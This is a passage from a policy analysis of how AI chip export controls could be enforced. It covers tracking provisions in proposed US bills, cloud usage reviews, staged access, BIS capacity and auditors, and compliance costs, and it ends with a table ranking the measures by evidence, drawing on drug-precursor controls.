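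Two less prominent provisions resemble precursor control more closely. Companies would have to tell BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, or showed signs of tampering, much as chemical suppliers report suspicious orders. The bill would also allow, but not require, Commerce to keep a record of the location and end user of every exported chip, even though random returns and most inspections would depend on that record.

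Of the other two bills, the AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and also addresses remote access. The MATCH Act concerns chipmaking machines. Nvidia has asked Congress to write the November rule into law.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the staff never put this in writing. But Nvidia now plans to require its customers to use a tool of this kind, so it is hard to believe that the basic idea is infeasible.

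### Reviewing use and starting small

A cloud provider can keep checking a customer after the sale, which helps against a front company whose paperwork was flawless when it signed up. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that auditors also review how much computing each cloud company provides to each customer, and they rate this as moderately effective. The provider would do the monthly review itself, and the auditor would mainly catch providers that chose not to check.

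Staged access would limit what a false customer gains before anyone notices. A provider could start a new customer on a tenth of its order and release the rest once the payments, logins and workload matched what the customer had said. Two weeks at a tenth of capacity would remove about 14 per cent of the computing from a 90-day run, a real loss for an honest start-up racing competitors. The evidence for staging is poor. Amarvel tried something similar on the DEA's informants, who got past it by paying on time.

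### Who would do the checking

Most of these measures depend on BIS staff to read reports or travel. BIS has been losing staff, and Avellar and Grunewald add that its budget is small and its technology outdated. The administration has requested $450 million for BIS in the 2027 fiscal year, which Avellar and Grunewald think would still be too little. In July 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren invoked a statutory power to demand information about what *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026), a release from the Senate Banking Committee's Democratic members, calls a failure to enforce the chip controls.

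Inspectors also lack a reliable list of what they should find. BIS's records show the chips shipped to a company over the years, not the chips it has today. Only one group of pre-approved data centres has to keep inventories and report twice a year.

Avellar and Grunewald would therefore leave much of the work to chip companies and to private auditors accredited by BIS, a system that does not yet exist. This is probably unavoidable, but Super Micro's auditors counted the servers in that warehouse too. Auditors who depend on the company they inspect for next year's contract have a reason to avoid hard questions. BIS could assign the auditors itself, charge companies a fee, and repeat a few of the inspections unannounced. Timed signals need the fewest people, and even the larger network would cost less than 3 per cent of the proposed BIS budget.

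### Costs for honest customers

Compliance costs fall hardest on small companies, because a provider with thirty customers needs much the same legal advice as one with thirty thousand. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have made providers identify every foreign customer, however small, despite the verification problems that Allison and Triolo pointed out. Heim and Egan's argument that such checks would be a light burden no longer holds, because it relied on ownership reports that the Treasury has since ended. A high threshold would be better, because a hospital renting eight chips would not have to fill in a form and the provider could focus on customers renting thousands.

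Some measures expose more private or commercially secret information than others. Timed signals reveal little about a customer. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, says they place a chip only to within about 50 miles, and notes that the bill bars any requirement for a "kill switch". Chinese officials have nevertheless questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia worries about losing foreign buyers' trust. Customer lists reveal far more, because a neocloud that gives its list to Nvidia shows its most important supplier who its customers are and how fast they are growing. An independent body could compare the lists without either side seeing the other's.

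Lawful users in poorer countries may find these checks harder to meet than a bank in London would. The November rule singles out five countries, including Indonesia and Brazil. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American server company with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that he supported safeguards but worried about "vilifying an entire region". He said customers who had already passed his company's checks now had to go through another layer of compliance. Governments could reduce the unfairness by treating data centres more lightly if they pass inspections, instead of judging them by their location.

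Strict rules may also send business elsewhere. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, reports that Nvidia told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China, and quotes the complaint that "It will definitely hurt business". Transformer suggests that buyers who dislike tracked chips may turn to Huawei, though Huawei's chips were well behind in 2025. While that gap remains, most buyers will probably accept a free monitoring tool, but they would be less willing to accept a three-month wait for a licence.

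### Ranking the measures

The table lists the measures from the strongest evidence to the weakest, counting evidence from both trades.

| Measure | Disguise it addresses | Best evidence | Who would run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates of need | Transshipment, false purpose | Mexico's import review; the African ephedrine orders | Nvidia, cloud providers, BIS |
| Notice to a second government | Brokers, false consignees | Three tons of fentanyl precursor stopped in 2025 | BIS and foreign ministries |
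| Continuing usage review | Fronts, false purpose | Microsoft's and Anthropic's records; workload experiments | Cloud providers, with auditors |
| Inspections and random returns | Replicas, diverted chips | Laboratory tests at Manzanillo; nuclear inspections | BIS or accredited auditors |
| Location verification | Transshipment | Prototype on H100s; Nvidia's tool | Chip makers |
| Duties on resellers | Brokers, straw purchasers | The gap is well documented, the remedy less so | Licensing authorities |
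| Shared refusals | Repeat attempts, split orders | Medicine logs, with poor results | BIS |
| Fast watch lists | New fronts, substitutes | Long use by INCB, no measured effect | BIS |
| Staged access | Fronts | None | Cloud providers |

Estimates rank first because they exposed two different schemes without an informant or a lucky search. Notifying a second government has stopped identifiable shipments, and it would rank first if most governments supported the rule being enforced. Usage review ranks above inspections because providers have already used their records to investigate customers, whereas inspectors in the best-known chip inspections apparently approved a warehouse full of replicas. Better inspections could easily rank above usage review.

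Location verification would quickly move up the ranking if Nvidia or BIS published a case in which the technique had caught a diverted chip. The low ranking of shared refusals is the least certain, because the medicine logs tracked cheap purchases by people who could recruit another buyer in an afternoon, and it is harder to find another plausible buyer for $170 million worth of servers.
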